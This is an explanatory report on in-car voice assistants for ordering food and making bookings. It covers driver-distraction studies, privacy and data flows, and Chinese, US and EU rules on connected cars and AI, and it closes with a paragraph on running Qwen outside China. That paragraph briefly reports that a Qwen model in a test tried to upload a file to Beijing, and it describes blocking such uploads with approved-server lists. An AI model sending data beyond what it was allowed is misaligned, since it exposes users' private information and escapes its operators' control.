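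Talking to Gemini was about as demanding as a phone call, which is still a noticeable load. Measured by missed signals, both were about 60 per cent of the way from the load of following the map to that of the word-and-sum task. The load didn't grow during longer conversations, at least up to 14 exchanges or six minutes, which is encouraging for orders that take several steps.

When drivers asked single questions, they looked at the screen more than one might expect: 16 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent when they only followed the map. Between glances they watched the road for an average of 3.9 seconds, less than the 6 seconds that Monk and colleagues consider enough to regain awareness of the traffic. This is probably because drivers had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini, which a wake phrase would make unnecessary.

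Monk and colleagues go somewhat further than their data when they conclude that the results support the safe use of such assistants in cars. Drivers did not miss a significantly smaller share of signals during single questions than during the word-and-sum task, and an average glance of 0.7 seconds doesn't rule out an occasional long one. Google paid for the study, helped to plan it and employs two of its five authors. The route included no motorways, and the drivers already used voice assistants at least three times a week. They chose their own topics, and nobody had to correct a wrong order.

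Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) got an even more favourable result in *ChatGPT on the Road*. Forty people with an average age of 24 drove a simulator three times: with no assistant, with an assistant that played fixed messages, and with one based on ChatGPT. They drove most steadily with ChatGPT. Their lane deviation measured 0.21, against 0.25 in the other two conditions, and their acceleration varied less.

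This is weak evidence about ordering, because the drivers didn't have to do anything except drive straight ahead. They could wait until the road was quiet to talk. A few asked for a lunch spot or a hotel, but the assistant only made suggestions. The study also didn't measure spare attention, so the steadier driving is an ambiguous result.

In *ELI*, Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model interface with 28 people. The interface negotiates with the driver about taking back control of an automated car, which is a different problem from ordering by voice.

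### Why an order is harder than a command

A driver can say "Open the window" and hear whether it worked, but ordering a meal involves a choice. If the assistant reads out three restaurants with the price, rating and waiting time of each, the driver has to remember nine facts while watching the traffic. Ordering this way may be closer to the word-and-sum task than to a chat with a friend, though nobody appears to have tested this.

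The hotel experiments give an idea of how long a booking can take. For *Evaluation of Speech Dialog Strategies for Internet Applications in the Car* (2013), Hofmann, Ehrlich and colleagues at the carmaker Daimler and the German research centre DFKI had 24 people book hotels by voice in a simulator, and analysed data from 23 of them. One system accepted only set commands, such as "Book a hotel", and asked for each detail in turn. The other accepted whole sentences with several details at once.

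A booking took about 30 turns with either system, mostly because people had to go through a list of hotels. The average booking took 105 seconds with commands and 92 seconds with free speech. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 2.6 kilometres in 92 seconds.

In the preliminary results, drivers steered less accurately when they spoke freely than when they used commands, with average deviations of 0.12 and 0.10 respectively. The later journal article, *Evaluation of speech-based HMI concepts for information exchange tasks* (Hofmann, Tobisch and colleagues, 2015), found no difference in distraction between the two ways of speaking. But people drove worse and looked away more when the system also displayed the booking. The researchers advised carmakers to show less on the display.

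A good language model could make a booking much shorter. Someone who asks for "my usual coffee" may need only two turns, one to order and one to confirm, but a family choosing dinner in an unfamiliar town may still need thirty. The number of choices probably matters more than whether the task counts as shopping.

Mistakes also add turns to the conversation. NHTSA's *Vehicle Voice Control Interface Performance Evaluation* describes frequent errors in drivers' use of voice systems and warns that tests including only error-free attempts would be unrepresentative. Assistants still misunderstand many requests, so a fair test of ordering by voice would have to include some wrong orders.

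Other experiments left out the difficult part of placing an order. *Beyond Voice Assistants* describes a 2024 road test in which drivers searched for places by talking to NOMI, the small robot on the dashboard of Nio's cars. They had to take the first suggestion that fitted the planned route, so they didn't have to compare options. In *The Effects of Using Taxi-Hailing Application on Driving Performance*, a 2018 experiment, drivers answered taxi orders by touch or speech but didn't place any themselves.

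None of these experiments covered payment, which requires the driver to listen closely to the total and the details, because a careless "yes" costs money. An assistant that can't see a difficult junction may also ask for confirmation halfway through it, when a passenger could notice and stop talking.

### A safer phone, or one more thing to do?

Whatever the car offers, some people will order on their phones while driving, and for them voice is very probably safer. Monk and colleagues cite studies in which researchers recorded ordinary people's driving. Tasks that needed the eyes and hands raised the risk of a crash, but hands-free conversations didn't, even though conversation slows reactions in experiments. The usual explanation is that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving more space or pausing the conversation.

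This is the best argument for voice ordering because it concerns real crashes rather than button presses. It may not fully apply to ordering, though, because people can pause a chat at any time but have to order from a café at the next exit before they reach it.

The argument against ordering by voice is that a convenient assistant leads drivers to place orders they would not otherwise have placed while driving. The companies want these extra orders, since an order that only moves from the phone to the car brings Alibaba little new business. *Connected consumption* (Global Highways, 2015) described voice ordering from the driver's seat and reported concern about the extra mental load.

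Drivers seem to want voice ordering. In *Drivers' Are Hungry for Voice Ordering via SoundHound*, a 2025 report on a survey by a company that sells voice ordering, nearly three quarters of respondents said they would probably use it in a car. The report also suggests that the car could offer a driver their usual breakfast when a café is two miles ahead. Such an offer starts a task the driver hadn't thought of, at a moment they didn't choose. About 63 per cent believed that voice ordering was safer than drive-throughs or apps, according to CXM's *The future of fast food*, but their opinion isn't a measurement of safety.

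A calculation with invented numbers shows what the balance depends on. Suppose 100 people order by phone while driving. Each spends 60 seconds on it at four times the normal crash risk, which adds as much risk as 180 seconds of ordinary driving. A voice order takes 90 seconds. If all 100 people switch to voice:

| Extra risk during a voice order | Added risk per order, in seconds of ordinary driving | Voice orders before the benefit is gone |
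|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 45 | 400 |
| 100% | 90 | 200 |

If voice ordering is nearly as safe as plain driving, even many new orders do little harm. If it doubles the risk, the benefit disappears once people order twice as often as before. In either case, if fewer people switched from their phones, a smaller increase in orders would cancel the benefit.

To answer this question, researchers would need to know how risky a voice order is and how many of the orders are new. A simulator study could help assess the risk by comparing the same meal order placed by voice, by voice with a screen, and on a phone. Crashes are too rare for such a study to measure. If there is one crash per million kilometres and drivers travel 1.5 kilometres during each order, about 150 crashes would happen during 100 million orders even if ordering had no effect. A 25% increase, to about 188, would stand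 out from random variation.

Only the companies have data on that scale. BYD sent its assistant, Didi Xia, to cars in batches, which would let it compare crashes and hard braking between cars that had the update and cars of the same model still waiting for it. It could also check how often people order while the car is moving. BYD is not known to have published such a comparison.

### What a car can block while it is moving

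It is unclear whether BYD lets drivers place an order while the car is moving, or limits ordering to parked cars or passengers. Hongqi and BMW have not announced ordering in their Qwen systems. Alipay and Banma haven't said what their voice payment system blocks while the car is moving.

The simplest limit is to lock the screen, hiding menus, photos and seating plans until the car stops and leaving only the spoken part of the order available. NHTSA's voluntary guidelines already recommend such locks for video and for typing text messages. The hotel experiments support this approach, since the display caused the measurable harm. But if the assistant then reads the whole menu aloud, the driver has to remember it instead of looking at it. It would be better to offer two or three choices and save the rest for a stop.

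A car with several microphones can work out which seat a voice comes from, so it could also accept long orders only from passengers and tell the driver to wait. This wouldn't remove the distraction completely, because the passenger will probably ask what the driver wants to eat.

Timing the assistant's questions better would be an easier improvement. The car's computers track its speed and steering angle, so they could delay a question during a turn or hard braking. The assistant should also keep the order open if the driver doesn't reply, so that drivers can watch the road without losing the order.

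### Chinese rules

China's main rule on distracted driving, in the 2004 regulations that implement the Road Traffic Safety Law, forbids drivers from using a hand-held phone, watching television or doing anything else that hinders safe driving. It doesn't mention voice assistants, so ordering hands-free seems to be legal in itself, though the police could presumably apply the general clause to a driver who was clearly not paying attention.

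The newer rules mostly cover how carmakers design and test cars. A mandatory standard, GB 4094-2026, requires physical controls for 19 functions, including gear selection, wipers, hazard lights and the switch that turns driver assistance off. The Next Web's *A rethink for China's carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026) reports that each control must be at least 10 millimetres square, stay in a fixed position and work without power. The standard applies to new model applications from July 2027 and to already approved models from January 2028. Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions* (2026), published twelve days before The Next Web's article, described the standard as a draft.

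This standard gives drivers a way to work the wipers if the assistant misunderstands them, but it doesn't limit what they can buy by voice. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, wants physical controls for only five functions, and a carmaker that leaves them out loses a star but can still sell the car.

Rules that four Chinese government bodies proposed on 10 October 2026 come closer to covering in-car assistants. Carmakers applying for approval of a new model from January 2027 would have to submit test evidence for virtual controls and "new human-machine interactions", according to Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026). They would have until July 2027 for models that already have approval. The draft adds 51 technical parameters, according to Yicai Global's *China Drafts Tighter Innovative Design, R&D Testing Rules for Cars* (2026). The industry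 ministry justified the proposal by saying that some companies had rushed out cars without enough validation, AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026) reported.

A voice assistant that takes orders could count as a new interaction, but it is unclear whether the ministry intends this. It is also unclear whether carmakers would have to measure distraction or only show that the software works.

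Driver assistance makes the question more pressing because people may feel freer to order dinner when the car is steering itself. They still have to watch the road and be ready to take over. About 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China in 2026 had systems that combine steering and speed control, according to *China erlässt verpflichtenden Standard für kombinierte Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, a July 2026 report from the People's Daily website. A mandatory safety standard for these systems takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers how the car interacts with the driver and how carmakers train users.

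## What happens to drivers' data, and can these cars be sold abroad?

An in-car assistant that orders dinner to arrive when the driver gets home needs the driver's spoken request, home address, current location and payment account. Several companies handle the order, and each gets part of this information.

No carmaker has published a full account of how data flows in cars that use Qwen, so the entries below are inferred from what the cars' assistants do.

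| Data | Could it stay in the car? | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Yes, if a model in the car interprets it | The carmaker, or the company that runs the cloud model, such as Alibaba Cloud |
| Voiceprint | Yes for choosing a playlist, probably not for payments | The carmaker, Alipay |
| Cabin images | Yes | The carmaker, if the car uploads them |
| Location and route | Only with stored maps and no live traffic | Amap, the carmaker, the company that runs the planning model |
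| Orders and bookings | No | Taobao Instant Commerce or Fliggy, the restaurant or hotel, the courier |
| Payments | No | Alipay, the bank, the seller |
| Remembered habits | Yes | The carmaker; each service also keeps its own order history |

The Chinese in-car privacy policies for BYD's Didi Xia, Hongqi's Lingxi cockpit and BMW's Qwen assistant should give details about how drivers' data is handled, but no public versions are known. Owners may see them only on the car's screen.

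BMW's *Instruction of Third-Party SDKs* lists more than 20 software packages used in its phone app in China, most of them from other companies. When a customer pays, Alipay's package collects identifiers of the phone, details of its Wi-Fi connection and a list of installed apps. One Tencent package requests the phone's location every four seconds while the map is open, and another compares a video of the customer's face with identity records. Alibaba Cloud's package uploads pictures and videos from the chat function. The list doesn't cover the car, but an assistant that uses maps and payments would probably share similar data.

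Tesla is more open about its suppliers. It names Volcano Engine as the provider in its August 2025 terms for its Chinese voice assistant, with Doubao for car commands and DeepSeek for conversation.

### How much privacy does on-device processing give?

Alibaba Cloud says running Qwen-Omni in the car ensures "robust privacy protection". This is plausible for microphone and camera data. For example, if the model detects a sleeping child and turns down the music, no image has to leave the car.

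Placing an order, by contrast, requires sending some data out of the car. If a driver says, "Get my usual noodles for two, I'll be home at seven, and don't tell my sister, it's her birthday," a model in the car can reduce this to a dish, a quantity, an address and a time. The recording and the remark about the sister can stay in the car, but the restaurant still needs the order, the courier needs the address and Alipay needs the amount. The address and arrival time together may also reveal that nobody is home before seven.

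Alibaba's claim is therefore true of at most part of the system. It has little relevance to the Hongqi or the BMW, which use Qwen in the cloud, or to cars with Banma's cloud-based assistant.

Carmakers could send less data even when a request needs the cloud. A search for nearby restaurants doesn't need the car's exact position. Rounding the latitude to a hundredth of a degree places the car in a band about 1.1 kilometres wide, which is precise enough for that search but not to identify a house. Directions with live traffic need the exact position. None of the companies is known to round locations this way.

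Outside researchers could test part of the privacy claim without breaking any encryption, by measuring how much data a car sends after each command. Six seconds of speech takes about 12,000 bytes even when compressed to 16 kilobits a second, far more than the same request as text, so researchers could often tell whether the recording leaves the car. Nobody is known to have published such a test of a Qwen car.

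Alibaba also promises a "proactive" assistant that makes suggestions based on the cabin, the user's habits and driving conditions. This makes privacy harder to protect. To suggest dinner when the children are complaining, the assistant has to follow the conversation, while one that waits for a wake phrase can discard everything else it hears.

### What Chinese law requires in the car

Five Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued provisions on automotive data security in August 2021. Under the two principles that directly affect voice assistants, companies should process data in the car unless they need to send it out, and the car should collect no data unless the driver chooses otherwise. The other two principles are that cameras and radars should be no more precise than their function requires and that companies should anonymise data as far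 as possible, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Automotive Data Security (for Trial Implementation)* (2021).

Schaub, Zhao and Fu (2021), lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, call these principles "advocative", meaning that companies are encouraged but not required to follow them. The lawyers still advise companies to comply, because regulators may use the principles as a standard when they demand changes. In April 2024 the Chinese car industry association listed 76 models from six companies, including BYD and Li Auto, that had passed tests against the principles, on points including in-car processing and no collection by default. The tests took place two years before Didi Xia, so they didn't cover how it handles data.

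The rules on sensitive personal information are binding. This category includes location tracks, sound, images and biometric data. To use it, a company must:

- tell the driver and passengers why it needs the data and how this affects them
- get separate consent, for a period the person can choose
- show when it is collecting data and offer an easy way to stop
- delete the data within ten working days if the person asks

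The use must also serve the person directly, as navigation or driving assistance does. The draft listed entertainment as an example, but the final version dropped it, and Schaub and colleagues advise caution about such uses. Ordering dinner serves the person who asked for it, but it is not among the examples either.

Voiceprints are a bigger problem because the provisions let a company collect biometric data only to improve driving safety, and only if it has sufficient need. Alipay uses voiceprints to approve payments, and BYD uses them to recognise speakers and remember their preferences. Alipay could argue that approving a payment by voice keeps the driver's hands on the wheel, but that argument is weak for remembering preferences such as a playlist. There is no known ruling on either use, and the restriction looks stricter than current industry practice.

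The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to every industry. It requires a company to get a person's separate consent before passing their personal information to another company that will decide for itself how to use it. Sharing the information with a contractor that follows the first company's instructions doesn't require this consent. Alibaba Cloud could be such a contractor when it runs Qwen for BMW, but Taobao and Alipay have their own customers and records, so they are probably independent recipients. If an owner deletes the assistant's memory in the car, Taobao still has the order history.

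The driver also can't consent for everyone in the cabin. A friend getting a lift has not accepted the carmaker's terms, and the law requires a parent's consent to process the data of a child under 14. Processing speech in the car and discarding it at once reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

#### Sending data out of China

Under the 2021 provisions, car-related personal information on more than 100,000 people is "important data". A company that holds such data must store it in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. BYD is almost certainly far above the threshold, and BMW's assistant would soon reach it too if it became popular.

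On 3 February 2026, the industry ministry, the CAC and six other authorities published guidance on identifying important data and transferring car data abroad, according to DLA Piper's *New guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* includes a full English translation and describes the guidance as part of an effort to advance such transfers.

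These rules matter most to foreign carmakers. If BMW sent its Chinese customers' speech to servers in Germany, it would need to meet all of these conditions. It can avoid the transfer by using Qwen on Alibaba Cloud in China. BMW hasn't said this is why it chose Qwen, but it would be a sensible reason.

### Chinese rules for AI services and agents

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the Chinese public. Providers may not collect personal information they don't need or unlawfully keep requests that identify the user. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Tesla's terms list a filing number for both of its Chinese AI models, so the filing system already covers some AI used in cars.

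A model that runs on the device may still require filing. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative AI services running on phones had completed filing, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Carmakers can reasonably expect the same treatment for a model such as AutoOmni.

Rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms may affect which restaurant the assistant suggests. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the rules cover search rankings and shopping recommendations. Providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not use people's preferences or buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. This protection is especially useful in a car, because someone who hears only two suggestions can't easily compare prices, and the assistant may have recorded that they always accept the first.

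The newest policy, a set of opinions issued by the CAC and two other government bodies in May 2026, deals directly with AI agents. The CAC answered questions about it on 8 May, two weeks after the Beijing show (Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) has a translation). China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say, and an agent may not go beyond what they have authorised.

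Searching for a restaurant would presumably fall into the last group. Payment is harder to classify, because an owner can authorise some purchases in advance and decide on others as they arise. The opinions are a policy document, not a law with its own penalties, though they support mandatory standards for agents in transport.

China is moving from broad principles to detailed rules based on risk, according to Zhao's *China's new AI rules* (2026). The country's cybersecurity standards committee consulted on a guide to the security of interactions between AI agents from 29 July to 12 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026). The guide would be relevant to the exchanges between Didi Xia and Alibaba's service agents. Separate rules on human-like AI took effect in July and could apply to the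 emotionally responsive conversation that BYD plans to sell.

### Has anyone been punished?

No carmaker is known to have been penalized over data from an AI assistant. The best-known Chinese data case in transport is that of the ride-hailing company DiDi, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fined 8.026 billion yuan in July 2022 for unlawful handling of data, including passengers' faces and locations. The case shows that Chinese regulators will impose very large fines for data violations, but it was unusual and also involved national security.

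Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, a figure that isn't specific to cars or privacy. In the same month, the industry ministry told major carmakers to look for safety risks in their own and their suppliers' products, and to strengthen data security and the control of software updates. It also announced inspections, according to a news bulletin from the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026).

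### The American rule on connected cars

In the United States, the obstacle to selling these cars is Chinese involvement in them, however well they protect data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025. The rule covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), but BIS says it doesn't apply to those already on the road.

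From model year 2027, a federal rule bars carmakers under Chinese ownership or control from selling new cars in the United States that contain connectivity hardware or covered software. The ban applies no matter who made the hardware or software (eCFR, *ICTS Supply Chain*, 2025). BYD and Geely therefore couldn't comply by replacing Qwen with an American assistant. A car from SAIC Volkswagen would also be barred, despite its German badge, because the venture has its headquarters in China.

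Other carmakers may sell connected cars, but not with covered software from a company under Chinese control. Software is covered if it directly enables either automated driving or the car's radio communication above 450 megahertz, which includes mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Whether a Qwen assistant is covered depends on how the carmaker builds it in. An assistant that passes a message to a separate modem arguably uses the connection without enabling it, but that argument is weaker if the assistant shares software with the connectivity system.

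The software ban has three exceptions that matter for Qwen:

- **Open-source software** is exempt if its complete human-readable source code is available. Qwen's downloadable weights are billions of numbers, so they probably don't qualify by themselves. A carmaker would also lose the exemption by adapting the software for its own product without sharing the changes.
- **Older software components** are exempt if they date from before 17 March 2026 and no company under Chinese control has altered or maintained them since. Qwen3-Omni came out in 2025 and might qualify. Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen4 are too new.
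- **Firmware**, which directly controls a piece of hardware, is exempt, but a language model is not firmware.

Carmakers must submit a declaration at least 60 days before the first sale or import of each model year. They must certify that the covered software has no link to China or Russia and keep supporting documents (DLA Piper, 2026). A carmaker that adds a Qwen model would have to be confident in its reading of the law, since a false certification can be a crime.

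A separate ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year, according to BIS. The rule was in force as of July 2026, with some exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations* lists three general authorisations, which permit certain transactions without individual approval. One sets up a registry of approved suppliers and products, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations*. This makes the rule easier to comply with for carmakers with complicated supply chains, but none of the three authorisations is known to open the market to BYD.

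### Alibaba and BYD on the Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and BYD to its list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list. Holland & Knight (2026) count 65 additions, made up of 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries. Fortune (2026) reported that an earlier version naming both companies had appeared in February, but the Pentagon withdrew it within minutes.

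The listing does not ban Americans from using Qwen or buying a BYD. Its main effects are on companies that sell to the Pentagon:

- The Pentagon may not sign contracts directly with listed companies from the end of June 2026. Limits on buying their products through third parties follow in June 2027, according to investingLive's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to China military-linked firms list* (2026).
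- Since 30 June 2026, it also may not contract with companies that employ certain lobbyists who work for a listed company. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) adds that listed companies face a higher risk of later Treasury restrictions.

A carmaker that sells vehicles to the US military therefore has a reason to avoid Alibaba as a supplier, even in models the military doesn't buy. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) notes that Congress has attached more and more restrictions to the list, so the consequences could grow. Investors seemed unworried at first. Alibaba's American shares fell by 1 per cent and BYD's by 0.7 per cent that day.

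### Europe: conditions, but no similar ban

The European Union lets Chinese carmakers sell connected cars. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. A carmaker needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and would normally need a person's explicit consent to identify them by voiceprint.

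Sending the data to China is harder. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a company has to add contractual safeguards and check whether Chinese law would undermine them. Access from China counts as a transfer even if the server is in Europe. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without sufficient protection. An assistant that sent European drivers' requests to Alibaba in China would have to meet the same requirements.

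BYD tells customers in France that it provides separate privacy notices for its app and its cars, and that the camera that monitors the driver has a physical cover. The cover is good protection because a software fault can't open it, but it doesn't block the microphone.

The EU's AI Act doesn't exclude models because they are Chinese. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people can tell they are talking to an AI system. An amendment in force since July postponed the stricter duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Ordering food is unlikely to count as high-risk, but inferring a driver's emotions from their voice or face could. That would affect an assistant that adapts its tone to the driver's mood.

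European policy may become more restrictive. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to let the EU limit high-risk suppliers from countries it considers a security concern. The Commission had connected vehicles in mind, among other areas. Unlike the American rule, the proposal would not automatically exclude every Chinese-owned carmaker.

### What carmakers use outside China

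Alibaba's plans for cars outside China were still unclear in late April, but BYD had already chosen another supplier. On 8 April, Cerence AI (2026), an American maker of voice software for cars, announced that its platform would run BYD's new assistant for global customers. The assistant was due to appear first in the ATTO 2 DM-i that spring. It uses Cerence's own language models, supports several languages and provides information about travel, music, sports and news. Cerence did not mention food orders or hotel bookings.

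BMW also uses different assistants in China and abroad. The Qwen assistant is for Neue Klasse cars built in China, according to Jing Daily's *BMW partners with Alibaba on AI tech for China vehicles* (2025) and Yicai Global's *BMW, Alibaba to Co-Develop AI for German Carmaker's Next-Gen Autos in China*. In January 2026, BMW announced that the iX3 would use technology from Amazon's Alexa+ elsewhere. The Tmall Genie assistant that Horn announced in 2019, before Qwen, was also for China only.

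Law is only one reason for this. Taobao Instant Commerce can't deliver food to a driver in Munich, and few Europeans have an Alipay account. Without Alibaba's services, Qwen is one language model among many, and a supplier such as Cerence already supports the languages needed and has experience with foreign carmakers.

Alibaba's affiliate Banma helped IM Motors and Roewe expand into Thailand, Australia, Europe, Latin America and the Middle East in 2025, according to Banma's company history. It is unclear from that history whether those cars have a Qwen model, so the work may have involved only Banma's operating system and apps.

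### Could a carmaker run Qwen outside China?

If a carmaker ran an open Qwen model on its own servers in Germany or the United States, this would solve some legal problems but not others:

| Rule | Effect of running Qwen on a local server |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Removes the transfer to China if nobody there has access; consent and deletion duties remain |
| EU AI Act | Little change, because the duties depend on what the system does and where people use it |
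| US rule, Chinese-controlled carmaker | No help; the ban on selling the car remains |
| US rule, other carmakers | Probably outside the software ban, which covers software running in the car |
| Pentagon list | No contract with Alibaba, but a military supplier would still need legal advice |

Under the American rules, a BMW that reached Qwen on a server in Texas might comply, while one that ran the model on its own chip might not, even though the second car could keep more of the driver's speech private. This follows from the definition of covered software, but no known BIS decision confirms it. A carmaker could easily decide that the legal risk isn't worth taking when American and European AI models are available.

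Local servers also don't guarantee that data stays local, since the Qwen model in Cohere's test tried to upload a file to Beijing. A model can send data only through the software around it, so a carmaker can block such uploads by allowing connections only to approved servers. The carmaker would need the same protection with a model from any other country, because an agent that can place an order can also send the driver's address to the wrong place.
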